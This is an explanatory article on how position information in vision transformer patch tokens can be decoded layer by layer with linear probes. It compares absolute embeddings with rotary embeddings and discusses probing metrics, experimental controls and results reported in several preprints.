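# How Well Patch Position Can Be Decoded Across the Layers of Vision Transformers

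## How a vision transformer receives and carries patch position

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence. Each patch gets a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which the network revises layer by layer for a task such as naming the object in the picture. The vector has to hold both what the patch shows and where it lies in the image. Researchers have tested how well a simple linear readout can recover the patch's position from its vector at each layer, and their results vary with the model, the layer and the method. Much of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

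Vision transformers supply image features to segmentation tools and to the vision–language models that answer questions about pictures. Many of these uses depend on where things are in an image, but Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that vision–language models still struggle with basic spatial relations.

### From image to patch tokens

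*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most later models follow. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels. With the usual 224 by 224 input and 16-pixel patches, this gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A trainable matrix E maps these values to a patch token, a vector of fixed width that represents the patch inside the network. In the "Base" size of the model, this width is also 768.

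The network orders the patch tokens left to right and top to bottom. It places a class token before them, a learned vector that corresponds to no patch, and predicts the image's class from that token's final state. Some later models add register tokens, which also correspond to no patch and give the network somewhere to store global information. The size of the grid depends on the patch size. DINOv2, which uses 14-pixel patches, gets 256 patch tokens from a 224-pixel image.

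### Blocks and the residual stream

The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. ViT-Base has 12 of them, numbered here from 0 to 11. A block consists of an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and an MLP step, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. If z is a token on entry to a block, the block computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

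where LN is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale before the step reads it. (The attention step also takes in all the other tokens, which the formula leaves out for brevity.) Both steps add their output to the token and never overwrite it. The running vector is known as the residual stream, and after the last block it equals the token's starting value plus every attention output and every MLP output along the way. Whatever enters at the start therefore stays in the sum unless a later addition cancels it.

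### Why attention needs a position signal

An attention step runs several heads in parallel, 12 in ViT-Base. For each token i, a head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ by multiplying the normalised token by three learned matrices. It then compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the width of the head (64 in ViT-Base), and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The indices i and j are only labels. Shuffling the patches leaves each query with the same set of keys, weights and values, so each patch's output moves with the patch. This property is called permutation equivariance and can be written as Attention(ΠZ) = Π Attention(Z), where Z is the stacked tokens and Π is any reordering of them.

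Layer normalisation and the MLP process each token separately, so the whole stack is permutation equivariant. Without a position signal, the class token ends in exactly the same state whether or not a photograph's patches are scrambled. Two identical patches in different corners of one image also keep identical vectors at every block, so no readout could distinguish them. Masked attention, which some language models use to hide later words from earlier ones, is not permutation equivariant, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes, but the standard vision transformer has no such mask.

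Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-Base without any position signal, as a "bag of patches". It reached 61.4% on ImageNet in a test that fits a linear classifier to five labelled images per class, compared with 64.2% with the standard signal. The loss is modest, so a network can classify many images without information about how their patches fit together. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much position information a network's tokens hold.

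### Adding a vector once

The original solution is the absolute position embedding. The network stores one learned vector eₚ for each grid cell p and adds it to the patch token before block 0:

zₚ = E xₚ + eₚ

where xₚ stands for the pixels in that cell. The residual stream thus starts as a sum of patch content and a vector that is the same for every image. A variant replaces the learned vectors with fixed sine and cosine waves of the row and column numbers.

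Learned embeddings start out random, with no information about the two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they acquire it during training. In a trained ViT-Large, cells near each other had similar embeddings, as did cells in the same row or column. The researchers took this to explain why embeddings built explicitly from rows and columns brought no gain (64.0% in the same five-image test). The exact pattern of similarity varied with the training settings.

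An added embedding makes position easy to read at the input. A linear readout with weights w returns

w · zₚ = w · E xₚ + w · eₚ

The position embedding depends only on the patch's cell in the grid, while the content term varies with the image. A readout can recover the cell if, along some directions, the position embeddings of different cells differ by more than the variation in patch content. The embedding space has 768 dimensions, and there are only 196 cells to separate. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to be similar, so patch content should vary strongly along relatively few directions and very little along others.

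Measurements mostly support this. Mannes and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's exact cell on entry to block 0, where chance accuracy was 0.5%. The classifiers were right for 99.9 to 100% of patches in three models with added embeddings. In a fourth, DINO, accuracy was only 69.2%, but it rose to 93.7% one block later. The formula allows for this, since content may vary widely along the directions that separate the cells. Poor fitting may also explain part of the shortfall, since the same preprint reports 96.6% for DINO at block 2 in one run of the classifier and 99.9% in another.

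Classifiers can decode a patch's position without the row-and-column pattern in the learned embeddings, as long as each cell has its own vector. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the cells using one fixed permutation, classifiers at block 2 still identified the cell almost without error.

Later blocks need not preserve this position information. A classifier predicts from the class token alone, so its training loss does not depend on the state of the patch tokens after the last block. An attention or MLP step can write a vector that cancels the position embedding, or add so much other content that position becomes a small part of the sum. However, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) expects later activations to retain a part from which position is linearly recoverable, because the embeddings enter by addition. The residual connections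 make that plausible, but they do not guarantee how large that part is at block 11.

### Rotating queries and keys in every block

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the tokens. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, devised it for text, where position is a single number. It splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, and a plane with turning rate θ,

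q′ₘ = R(mθ) qₘ  and  k′ₙ = R(nθ) kₙ

where R(α) is a rotation by the angle α. Turning both vectors by the same amount leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the angles counts:

q′ₘ · k′ₙ = qₘ · R((n − m)θ) kₙ

The attention score therefore depends on the content of the two tokens and on the offset between them.

Because a patch's position in an image has two coordinates, the common "axial" version turns half of the planes by the patch's row and the other half by its column. A ViT-Base head of width 64 has 16 planes for each. For a head of this width, Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, set the axial version's turning rates at θₜ = 100^(−t/16), with t running from 0 to 15. From one side of a 14-cell grid to the other, the fastest plane makes about two full turns and the slowest turns roughly 10 degrees, so the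 planes encode offsets at very different scales.

Heo and colleagues argued that the axial scheme handles diagonal directions poorly because each plane follows a single axis. They proposed a "mixed" version, in which a plane rotates by θˣx + θʸy and the network learns both rates separately for every head and block. *A Circular Argument* (2025) also links the axial version to grid-like attention patterns.

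The values stay unrotated. *Translution* (2025) writes the procedure out step by step: the input is the patch projection alone, the rotation acts on queries and keys, and the head then sums ordinary values. In the notation used above, a model with RoPE as its only position signal starts from

zₚ = E xₚ

and a probe at the entry to block 0 can find only what the pixels themselves give away, such as sky near the top of a photograph. Position first reaches the residual stream through the attention weights, which decide how much of each value a token receives. The same rotations then act again in every later block. They encode offsets and no absolute location, so a patch's row and column number must come from some further cue, for which the border of the image is the obvious candidate.

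### The models that recur

Most probing studies draw on the same few families of trained networks.

| Model | Training objective | Position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Predict class labels, usually on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k | Learned absolute embedding |
| DeiT, DeiT-III | Predict class labels on ImageNet-1k, with heavy image augmentation | Learned absolute embedding |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | Learned absolute embedding |
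| MAE | Reconstruct hidden patches from the visible ones | Fixed sine-and-cosine absolute embedding |
| DINO | Produce matching outputs for different crops of an image, without labels | Learned absolute embedding |
| DINOv2 | DINO's objective plus a prediction task on masked patches, with more data | Learned absolute embedding |
| DINOv3 | Label-free successor to DINOv2, with more data again | RoPE |
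| SAM | Predict class labels on ImageNet-1k, with an optimiser that favours flat minima | Learned absolute embedding |

In Mannes and colleagues' work, SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, not the Segment Anything Model. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) used this optimiser to train their classifiers in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*. Mannes and colleagues also test AugReg, another ImageNet classifier with a learned embedding, and several classifiers with RoPE, three of which were trained at least partly with Heo and colleagues' recipe.

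The training objective, as well as the position signal, affects how well position can be decoded. In *What DINO saw* (2026), linear probes recovered horizontal and vertical position much better from the DINO series, including DINOv3, than from DeiT, CLIP or EVA02. DINOv3 and EVA02 both use rotary position embeddings (RoPE).

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe is a deliberately simple model that learns from the hidden vectors of an already trained network. Researchers freeze the network, run many images through it, and store the patch tokens at a chosen block with the cell each came from. They then train a classifier or regression to predict the cell from the token, and test it on new data. To choose among 196 cells, the classifier computes one weighted sum of the token's entries per cell and picks the cell with the largest sum. A regression needs only one weighted sum to estimate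 a row number.

The probe is limited to weighted sums so that it can use only position information that already lies along some direction of the vector. A more powerful decoder might compute position from scattered hints. A block's query, key and value matrices are also linear, so the next attention step can directly access any position information that the probe can decode. Probing cannot show whether the network uses that information.

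Researchers use probes to study three questions about position in vision transformers. The first is how the decodability of position changes with depth, since an added embedding is strongest at the input, while rotary embeddings have not yet affected the patch vectors there. The second is whether position and image content compete for space in the vector, so that one weakens as the other grows, or whether 768 dimensions are enough for both. The third is whether position occupies a few directions of its own or is spread across features that also describe what the patch shows.

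## How position is measured, and what each score can show

Researchers measure the position information in patch tokens in four main ways. They train probes to predict a patch's exact grid cell, its row or column, or its coordinates, or they compare the similarity of two tokens with the distance between their patches. The same tokens can score well on one measure and badly on another, so any claim that position fades or persists with depth depends on the measure used.

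### The four scores

Exact-position accuracy treats every grid cell as a class. For a patch token h, a linear classifier with weights w_c and a bias b_c for each cell c picks

ĉ = argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c)

The score is the share of held-out tokens for which the predicted cell ĉ is the true cell. Chance is 1/196, or about 0.5%, on a 14 by 14 grid. Every mistake counts equally, whether the classifier picks a neighbouring cell or one in the opposite corner.

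Row and column classification uses one 14-class classifier for rows and another for columns, so chance accuracy on each axis is 1/14, or 7.1%. Splitting the axes lets researchers see whether a network has lost one coordinate and kept the other.

Coordinate R² comes from a linear regression that predicts a number, such as the patch's row rᵢ. If r̂ᵢ is the prediction and r̄ the average row,

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

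A perfect regression scores 1, and one that always predicts the average row scores 0. On held-out patches, the score is negative when the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. *What DINO saw* attributes its negative scores to patches whose vectors are distributed differently from those of the training patches.

The spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) needs no trained probe. For each pair of tokens i and j, it takes the cosine similarity of their vectors and the number of grid steps between them:

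Sᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

Dᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + |cᵢ − cⱼ|

SSDC = Spearman correlation of Sᵢⱼ with −Dᵢⱼ, over all pairs i < j

Here r and c are row and column numbers. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so SSDC does not depend on how steeply similarity drops with distance. A 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches. An SSDC of 1 means that closer patches always have more similar vectors, and 0 means that similarity has no overall tendency to rise or fall with distance. Cosine similarity is computed from the whole vector, so position information along a few weak directions has little effect on SSDC, although a probe may decode it easily.

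### Where the scores part

Suppose a readout estimates each coordinate on a 14-cell axis with an error of −1, 0 or +1, all equally likely. (The example ignores the edges of the grid.) The 14 positions have a variance of (14² − 1)/12 = 16.25, and the mean squared error is 2/3. Therefore

R² = 1 − 0.67/16.25 ≈ 0.96

The readout gets the row right only one time in three. If it gets the column right equally often, and its row and column errors are independent, it predicts the exact cell 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 11% of the time.

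A second readout might output the correct row 90% of the time and otherwise pick one at random. Its mean squared error would be 0.1 × 2 × 16.25 = 3.25, giving an R² of 0.80. It would be correct almost three times as often as the first readout but would have a lower R², because its few large misses add more squared error than the first readout's many small ones.

The same R² also corresponds to a larger error, in cells, on a finer grid. An R² of 0.80 corresponds to a typical error of 1.8 cells on a 14-cell axis, but 7.4 cells on the 57-cell axis of an 800-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches.

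Results for DINOv2 may be a real case of high R² with low exact-position accuracy. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that exact-position accuracy falls to about 20% in the deepest blocks, while *What DINO saw* finds that R² stays fairly steady across layers. The two preprints used different model sizes and images, so they are not a controlled comparison. But their results are compatible if tokens in the deepest blocks still encode a patch's rough location but not its exact cell.

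The reverse can also happen, as it did when Mannes and colleagues permuted the learned embeddings among the cells. The table gives SSDC and exact-position accuracy at block 2 for that test and for embeddings set to zero, with patch contents shuffled in every case.

| Model | Intact | Embeddings permuted | Embeddings set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 0.76 / 100.0% | 0.01 / 100.0% | 0.01 / 0.6% |
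| DINO | 0.47 / 99.9% | 0.01 / 99.9% | 0.01 / 0.5% |
| AugReg | 0.75 / 100.0% | 0.01 / 100.0% | 0.01 / 0.5% |
| SAM | 0.55 / 100.0% | 0.00 / 100.0% | 0.01 / 0.6% |

When position vectors are scrambled, each cell still has its own vector, so a classifier can decode exact position perfectly. SSDC drops sharply, however, because neighbouring cells no longer have similar vectors. The score is then the same as for a network with no position vectors, so SSDC cannot show that position is still decodable.

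A high coordinate R² implies a grid-like code only if the regression is tested on grid cells that were absent from its training data. In a space of 768 dimensions, 196 different vectors will usually be linearly independent, so a regression trained on every cell can assign each cell any number, including its correct row, even if the embeddings are scrambled. Mannes and colleagues split their regression data by image, so every cell appears in training. *What DINO saw* trains each regression on about 2.5% of the patches in one image and tests it on the others. That regression can predict the coordinates of the held-out cells only if the vectors change in a regular way across the grid.

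### The study that introduced SSDC

SSDC and the patch-shuffling test come from an earlier preprint, *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026). Mannes trained small models from scratch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each model had 12 blocks, vectors of width 384 and about 22 million parameters. Mannes compared five versions: learned embeddings, fixed sine-and-cosine embeddings, RoPE, no position signal, and embeddings combined with a fresh shuffle of the patches at every training step. The main results are averages over four random seeds.

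Before training, the model without a position signal had an SSDC of 0.57 to 0.64 on ordinary images. Neighbouring patches often look alike, and a network with random weights preserves some of that similarity. A high SSDC on ordinary images is therefore not evidence that a network represents position.

Mannes then shuffled the patches at inference and left the position signals in place. SSDC fell to almost zero at every layer of the trained model that had no position signal, but remained substantial in the models with learned embeddings, sine-and-cosine embeddings or RoPE. It peaked within the first few layers when the signal was an added embedding and rose more gradually with RoPE.

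The model trained on shuffled patches also collapsed, although it had embeddings. Mannes concluded that grid-like organisation needs a stable link between embedding and image location during training. As in the permutation experiment, a classifier might still have identified each slot by its distinct vector, so the result does not show that this model's tokens had lost the information about their slots.

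The study also linked SSDC to robustness. Under heavy JPEG compression, the models with added embeddings lost about 43% of their clean accuracy and the RoPE model lost 30%, compared with 65% for the model without a position signal and 63% for the one trained on shuffled patches. Mannes then tested the learned embeddings at reduced strength during inference. SSDC under shuffling rose across the first block by 0.47 at full strength, by 0.05 at half strength, and not at all at 0.4 of full strength. The loss from compression grew to 60% at half strength and 63% at 0.4.

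These figures fit the idea that a grid-like code protects a network when image content is poor. But as Mannes acknowledges, shrinking the embeddings weakens both the position signal and the organisation it produces, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Mannes calls SSDC a coarse proxy and recommends it for comparisons between layers or conditions.

### Controls for image content

In ordinary photographs, content such as sky partly reveals a patch's position. Patch shuffling removes this cue by rearranging the patch contents after the first projection while leaving each slot's embedding or rotation in place. A piece of sky is then equally likely to land in any slot, so whatever a probe decodes must come from the position signal. However, the network has to process a scrambled picture unlike anything in its normal training, and its attention may mix the tokens differently than in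 an intact photograph. Mannes therefore treats SSDC under shuffling as an indication of how far spatial structure depends on the slots, and does not claim that it completely separates position from content.

Another approach is to use images with no layout to exploit. *What DINO saw* used 100 electron micrographs of materials such as powders and fibres, 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise. The patches stay in order, but a typical micrograph of powder has no top or bottom. Some of the textures, however, had gradients of colour, contrast or depth. The researchers suggest that these gradients may explain why a DINOv2 model they had altered to suppress position had an R² of 0.26 on textures but negative scores on micrographs and noise.

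Removing the position signal altogether gives a floor for each score. For added embeddings, Mannes and colleagues set the vectors to zero; for RoPE, they replaced every rotation with no rotation at all. With patches shuffled as well, SSDC was at most 0.021 in the first group and between 0.008 and 0.029 in the second. Row and column classifiers on the RoPE models scored 7.5 to 8.1% at block 4, close to chance. This rules out some other source of position in the network or the test procedure. The preprint also uses the floor to put its RoPE models on a common scale:

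normalised SSDC = (observed − floor) / (intact − floor)

The result is 0 for the model without its RoPE rotations and 1 for the intact model. It is undefined at the input to block 0, because RoPE has not yet been applied and the two reference values are equal.

### Controls for the probe

A probe can also score well because of a flaw in how researchers fit or test it. To check for this, Mannes and colleagues fitted their regressions to shuffled labels, which broke the link between tokens and coordinates. R² fell to about zero, whereas a clearly positive score would have suggested that information had leaked from the training data into the test data.

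*What DINO saw* used a random target ramp for the same purpose, replacing the smooth gradient across the image with random values. R² was low for all three models tested. This check matters because the training sets are small. The micrographs were 600 to 800 pixels wide, so 2.5% of their patches is only about 45 to 80, while the small DINOv2 model has 384 channels. A regression with more weights than examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, whatever the target. The low R² on the random ramp shows that such a fit does not carry over to the held-out patches.

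Tokens from one image share colours and textures, and attention spreads information about the whole picture among them. A probe trained and tested on the same image may therefore rely on a cue that works only in that image. *What DINO saw* measured this effect by moving probes between images. DINOv2's R² was 0.80 on held-out patches of the same micrograph, 0.59 on another micrograph and 0.49 on a texture, so about a quarter of the original score depended on the particular micrograph. Splitting the data by image guards against this. Mannes and colleagues did so for their coordinate regressions, with 600 images for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing, but one of their exact-position experiments held out individual tokens rather than whole images.

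### How much the probe's training matters

Two probes of the same form can give different accuracies for the same tokens. Mannes and colleagues passed DINO's tokens at block 2 through a sparse autoencoder, a model that rebuilds hidden vectors from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary, and tested how much position information the rebuilt tokens retained. Exact-position accuracy was 82.1% in one run, 85.8% in another and 96.8% in a third. The original tokens scored 95.9% in the first run and 99.9% in the third, so the apparent loss from the autoencoder fell from 13.8 percentage points to 3.1.

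According to the preprint, the 96.8% result comes from a rerun that chose the training epoch on validation data, whereas the earlier runs reported the best test score from any epoch. Some other difference between the runs must account for most of the jump, because picking the best test score should raise a result, and the researchers checked more than 400 probes and found that it added at most 0.7 points. Scores for the rebuilt tokens of the other three models varied by 0.3 points or less, which suggests that DINO's position information is unusually hard for this classifier to fit.

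DINOv3's scores suggest a similar problem. At block 4, a row classifier was right for 75.4% of tokens and a column classifier for 77.2%, so both must have been right for at least 52.6%. A linear exact-position classifier could match this by adding the row and column weights for each cell, but the trained one scored only 31.9%. The figures come from separate runs, which may explain part of the difference, but the 196-class classifier also had far fewer examples per class. Exact-position accuracy is best read as a lower limit on what a linear readout could achieve.

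### What a probe cannot show

A powerful probe may learn a task largely by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this in language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

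On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, which favours linear probes. The results also cast doubt on ranking layers by accuracy alone, because ELMo's second layer had higher selectivity than its first (31.4 points against 26.0) despite slightly lower accuracy (96.6% against 97.2%).

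Control tasks are awkward to apply to patch position. If researchers give each grid cell a random label, a probe can predict the labels of new tokens only by identifying the cell each came from, so success would be evidence that the tokens contain position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this fact in language models. It assigns one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning to measure how far position can explain another probe's success. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects more broadly that control tasks rely on the assumption that the hidden vectors contain nothing that helps to solve them.

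Randomly renaming the cells does not change the problem of classifying exact position, so selectivity would be zero by design. Random labels are more useful for testing rows. Researchers could compare a classifier for the 14 real rows with one for 14 random groups of cells. Higher accuracy on the real rows would suggest that the position code follows the grid.

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe decodes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy shows only that the hidden vectors correlate with the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could learn to predict a property from language models' vectors even though the property never varied in the models' training data and so could not help with the task. An added position embedding might similarly stay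 decodable in a vision transformer that does not use it.

A model can use position poorly even when a probe decodes it perfectly. Permuting the position embeddings in the supervised ViT-B left exact-position accuracy at 100% but reduced image classification accuracy from 81.2% to 28.5%. The classifier evidently depended on the arrangement of the position vectors, which the exact-position probe could not detect.

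A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may encode position in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *What DINO saw* found the same trends with a small nonlinear probe as with a linear one, which makes such a hidden encoding less likely in the models it covers. To establish whether a network uses position, researchers have to alter the position information during inference and measure the effect on the output.

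## Exact-position accuracy from block to block

In vision transformers with added position embeddings, a linear classifier can identify the exact grid cell of almost every patch in the early blocks. By the last block, accuracy ranges from 8% to 91%, depending on the network. Mannes and colleagues measured the decline in four ViT-Base models, each with a 14 by 14 grid. They shuffled the patch contents of 1,000 ImageNet images and trained a separate classifier on the tokens entering each block. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and chance is 0.5%.

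| Network | Block 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 44.7 | 26.8 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| AugReg | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 66.9 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| SAM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 |

The supervised ViT-B loses 50 percentage points of accuracy between blocks 4 and 6 and then declines more slowly. AugReg starts to fall later and keeps falling through the last block. DINO levels off near 70%, and SAM loses less than 9 points from the first block to the last.

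Even 8.1% accuracy is about 16 times chance. A classifier that narrowed a patch's position to 12 cells and guessed among them would do about as well, so the supervised network's late tokens may still encode a patch's rough location.

The training objective does not explain the ranking. The three networks trained to predict class labels have the highest late score and the two lowest, while DINO, which was trained without labels, falls in between. AugReg and SAM have the same architecture, training set (ImageNet-1k) and task, but their scores differ by 56 points on entry to block 11. Their optimisers and training recipes differed, and the preprint does not test which of these matters.

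A network's exact-position accuracy in its late blocks is also a poor indicator of how well it classifies images. On the preprint's evaluation images, the supervised ViT-B classified 81.2% correctly and SAM 81.0%.

These profiles come from one unreplicated preprint, with one set of classifiers per network. The preprint is also inconsistent about the test data. The caption to these results says that 10% of tokens were held out, while the appendix describes splitting by whole image. The difference should matter little here because, with shuffled contents, recognising the image barely helps a classifier identify a token's cell.

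### DINO's low score at the input

DINO's 69.2% at block 0 is odd, because each cell adds its own fixed vector there, as in the other networks. Shuffling makes this case simple enough to work out what a classifier could achieve. A token z in cell c is still the cell's position embedding e_c plus projected patch content, but the content now has the same distribution in every cell. If that distribution is roughly Gaussian, with mean ū and covariance Σ, the best possible classifier picks the cell with the largest score

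s_c(z) = e_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − ū) − ½ e_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ e_c

This is a weighted sum of the token's entries plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. When the classifier has to choose between just two cells, a and b, its error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

Δ² = (e_a − e_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e_a − e_b)

Δ is the distance between the two position embeddings, measured against how much content varies in the same direction. At Δ = 2 the classifier picks the wrong cell 16% of the time, and at Δ = 6 about 0.1% of the time. (Mannes and colleagues read the tokens after layer normalisation, so the formula is only approximate for their probe.)

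DINO's score could therefore be low because the position embeddings of some cells are too close together relative to the content, or because training stopped before the probe found the best weights. The settings reported with the results imply about 6,900 training steps. If position lies along directions in which the tokens vary little, the probe needs large weights there, and these can take many steps to grow. The researchers standardised each channel, but this does not solve the problem if the relevant directions combine many channels.

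The second explanation seems more likely because DINO's accuracy at block 2 varied so much across the preprint's runs. Researchers could check this by computing s_c directly from DINO's stored embeddings and a sample of projected patches, which would give a good estimate of the attainable accuracy without gradient training.

The rise to 93.7% at block 1 fits both explanations. No new position signal enters between the two readings, but a block can make position easier to decode. If a token attends mostly to nearby cells, their varied contents partly cancel in the average, while their similar position embeddings reinforce each other.

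DINO's later scores may be too low as well. In one control, the researchers replaced its tokens at block 2 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, which lost about 14% of their variance. Accuracy on entry to block 11 rose from 68.8% to 77.3%. The reconstruction could use only the position information already in the original tokens, so the most likely reason for the rise is that it removed other variation that had been obscuring position. In the other three networks, reconstruction slightly lowered the late scores.

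### Supervised training compared with DINOv2

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports a second set of profiles, for a supervised ViT-B and a DINOv2 ViT-B with register tokens. The researchers ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through both, with the patches in their normal order. At each of the 12 layers, they trained a classifier to predict a patch's exact cell, out of 196 for the supervised network and 256 for DINOv2.

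Both networks scored almost perfectly in the early layers. DINOv2 then stayed well above the supervised network in layers 5 to 8, but both ended at about 20%. That score represents slightly more precise location information in DINOv2 because its grid is finer. An accuracy of 20% is 51 times chance with DINOv2's 256 cells and 39 times chance with the supervised network's 196.

The researchers seem to have tested these classifiers on their own training data. According to the appendix, the training set has 1.28 million tokens, which is every patch of the 5,000 images on DINOv2's grid, and the probe "is evaluated on all tokens". They mention no held-out set. Accuracy on training data usually overstates accuracy on new data, because a classifier can fit accidents of the sample. The effect is probably modest here, since the classifier has about 5,000 examples per cell to learn 768 weights. It is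 unlikely to explain DINOv2's clear advantage in the middle layers, but it could have raised both final scores by a few points.

### Why the supervised networks end at 8% and 20%

The two preprints report different final accuracies for a supervised ViT-B, 8.1% and about 20%. Both models use 196 cells, so grid size cannot explain the gap, but several other differences could.

A difference in checkpoint, meaning the particular set of trained weights, may be enough to explain the 12-point gap. Mannes and colleagues used a model that Google pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The other preprint specifies only a supervised ViT-B/16 from the timm library, which offers several. Late accuracy varies by 83 points among the three label-trained networks in the table, so a 12-point gap between two supervised checkpoints would be unsurprising.

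Image order should also raise the second score, because on ordinary photographs the probe can use content cues as well, and the network's attention works on a normal picture.

The amount of training data for the probe affects accuracy in the same direction. Holding out 10% of the tokens from 1,000 images leaves about 900 training examples per cell for 768 weights, so the probe is likely to overfit, which lowers its accuracy on held-out tokens. The classifiers in the other preprint had more than five times as much data, and overfitting could only have raised their scores. Low scores are especially sensitive to the setup. When Mannes and colleagues removed the supervised network's positional features at block 2, three runs with different amounts of data and different test splits gave 16.6%, 21.5% and 22.9%.

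The difference in where the two papers measured has the opposite effect. Mannes and colleagues took their last reading before block 11, while the other preprint describes block outputs, so its last reading should come after that block. If accuracy keeps falling, the later reading should be lower, but it is higher.

The final block may remove an especially large amount of position information. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that the last layer of the networks it studied acts like a learned pooling operation, spreading information about the whole image across all tokens. Individual patches still gave the right class 75.75% of the time on average, and the best-performing patch 80.16%. If this block makes tokens nearly interchangeable, exact-position accuracy may fall sharply there, even in a network like SAM that preserves position until then. Testing this would require a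 probe after block 11 in the four networks from the table.

A simple experiment could explain most of these differences. Using one checkpoint, researchers could train the same probe on ordered and shuffled versions of the same images and measure its accuracy at every block's input and at the final output. Repeating this with 1,000 and 5,000 images and a proper held-out set would show how much the probe itself contributes to the accuracy.

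### Earlier evidence from 2021

The evidence from before these classifiers is less direct and seems to conflict. One study found that tokens in late layers still match their own part of the image, while another found that semantic information replaces positional information with depth. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested whether a readout could identify a token's exact grid cell.

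Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared tokens in the final block with patches of the input image. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors group the same examples in the same way. Let X hold one token's vector for each of m images, and Y the pixels of one input patch for the same images. The method computes the similarities between all pairs of images, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and then

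CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC compares the two tables of similarities after subtracting their averages. The result is high if images with similar patches at that location also have similar tokens.

In networks that classify from a class token, tokens in the interior of the grid were most similar to the patch at their own location. Tokens at the edge also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge. Tokens matched their own locations much less closely in a vision transformer that the researchers trained to classify from the average of all patch tokens (global average pooling).

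This shows that a late token still reflects its own patch's content, but not that it encodes the patch's position. For a given grid cell, the positional component is the same in every image, so centring removes it before CKA compares the representations. A token could lose all information about its row and column and still score highly because the residual stream had preserved its content. Raghu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with an exact-position accuracy of 8.1%.

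The same study fitted linear classifiers to single tokens to predict the image's class, using ten labelled images per class. In late layers, classifiers on patch tokens were inaccurate in a network with a class token but accurate in one with pooling, where a single token worked about as well as all of them combined. The researchers concluded that pooling leads the network to learn similar, global representations in its late tokens. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* later found that patch tokens can also become global in a network with a class token, so whether they do may depend on the checkpoint, the readout, or both.

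*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (2021) applied principal component analysis to patches' attention keys at several layers of a supervised vision transformer and DINO, using 18 images of animal faces. This method finds the directions of greatest variation. In shallow layers, the leading components grouped patches mostly by location. In deep layers, they separated the animal from the background, and intermediate layers showed both patterns.

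The analysis was visual, with no accuracy score. It shows which kind of variation is largest, but position can drop out of the leading components and still be easy to decode from weaker ones. In DINO, for example, the leading components shifted from position to meaning, yet Mannes and colleagues' classifiers still identified 68.8% of cells at block 11. The images also complicate the interpretation, because animal portraits tend to have similar layouts, so a patch's location partly predicts its content.

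The study also reported that, in intermediate layers, keys and queries had more positional bias than values or the tokens themselves. The matrices that produce keys and queries are linear, so they can amplify position information already in the normalised token but cannot create it. This suggests that position has more influence on which tokens attend to each other than on the information passed between them.

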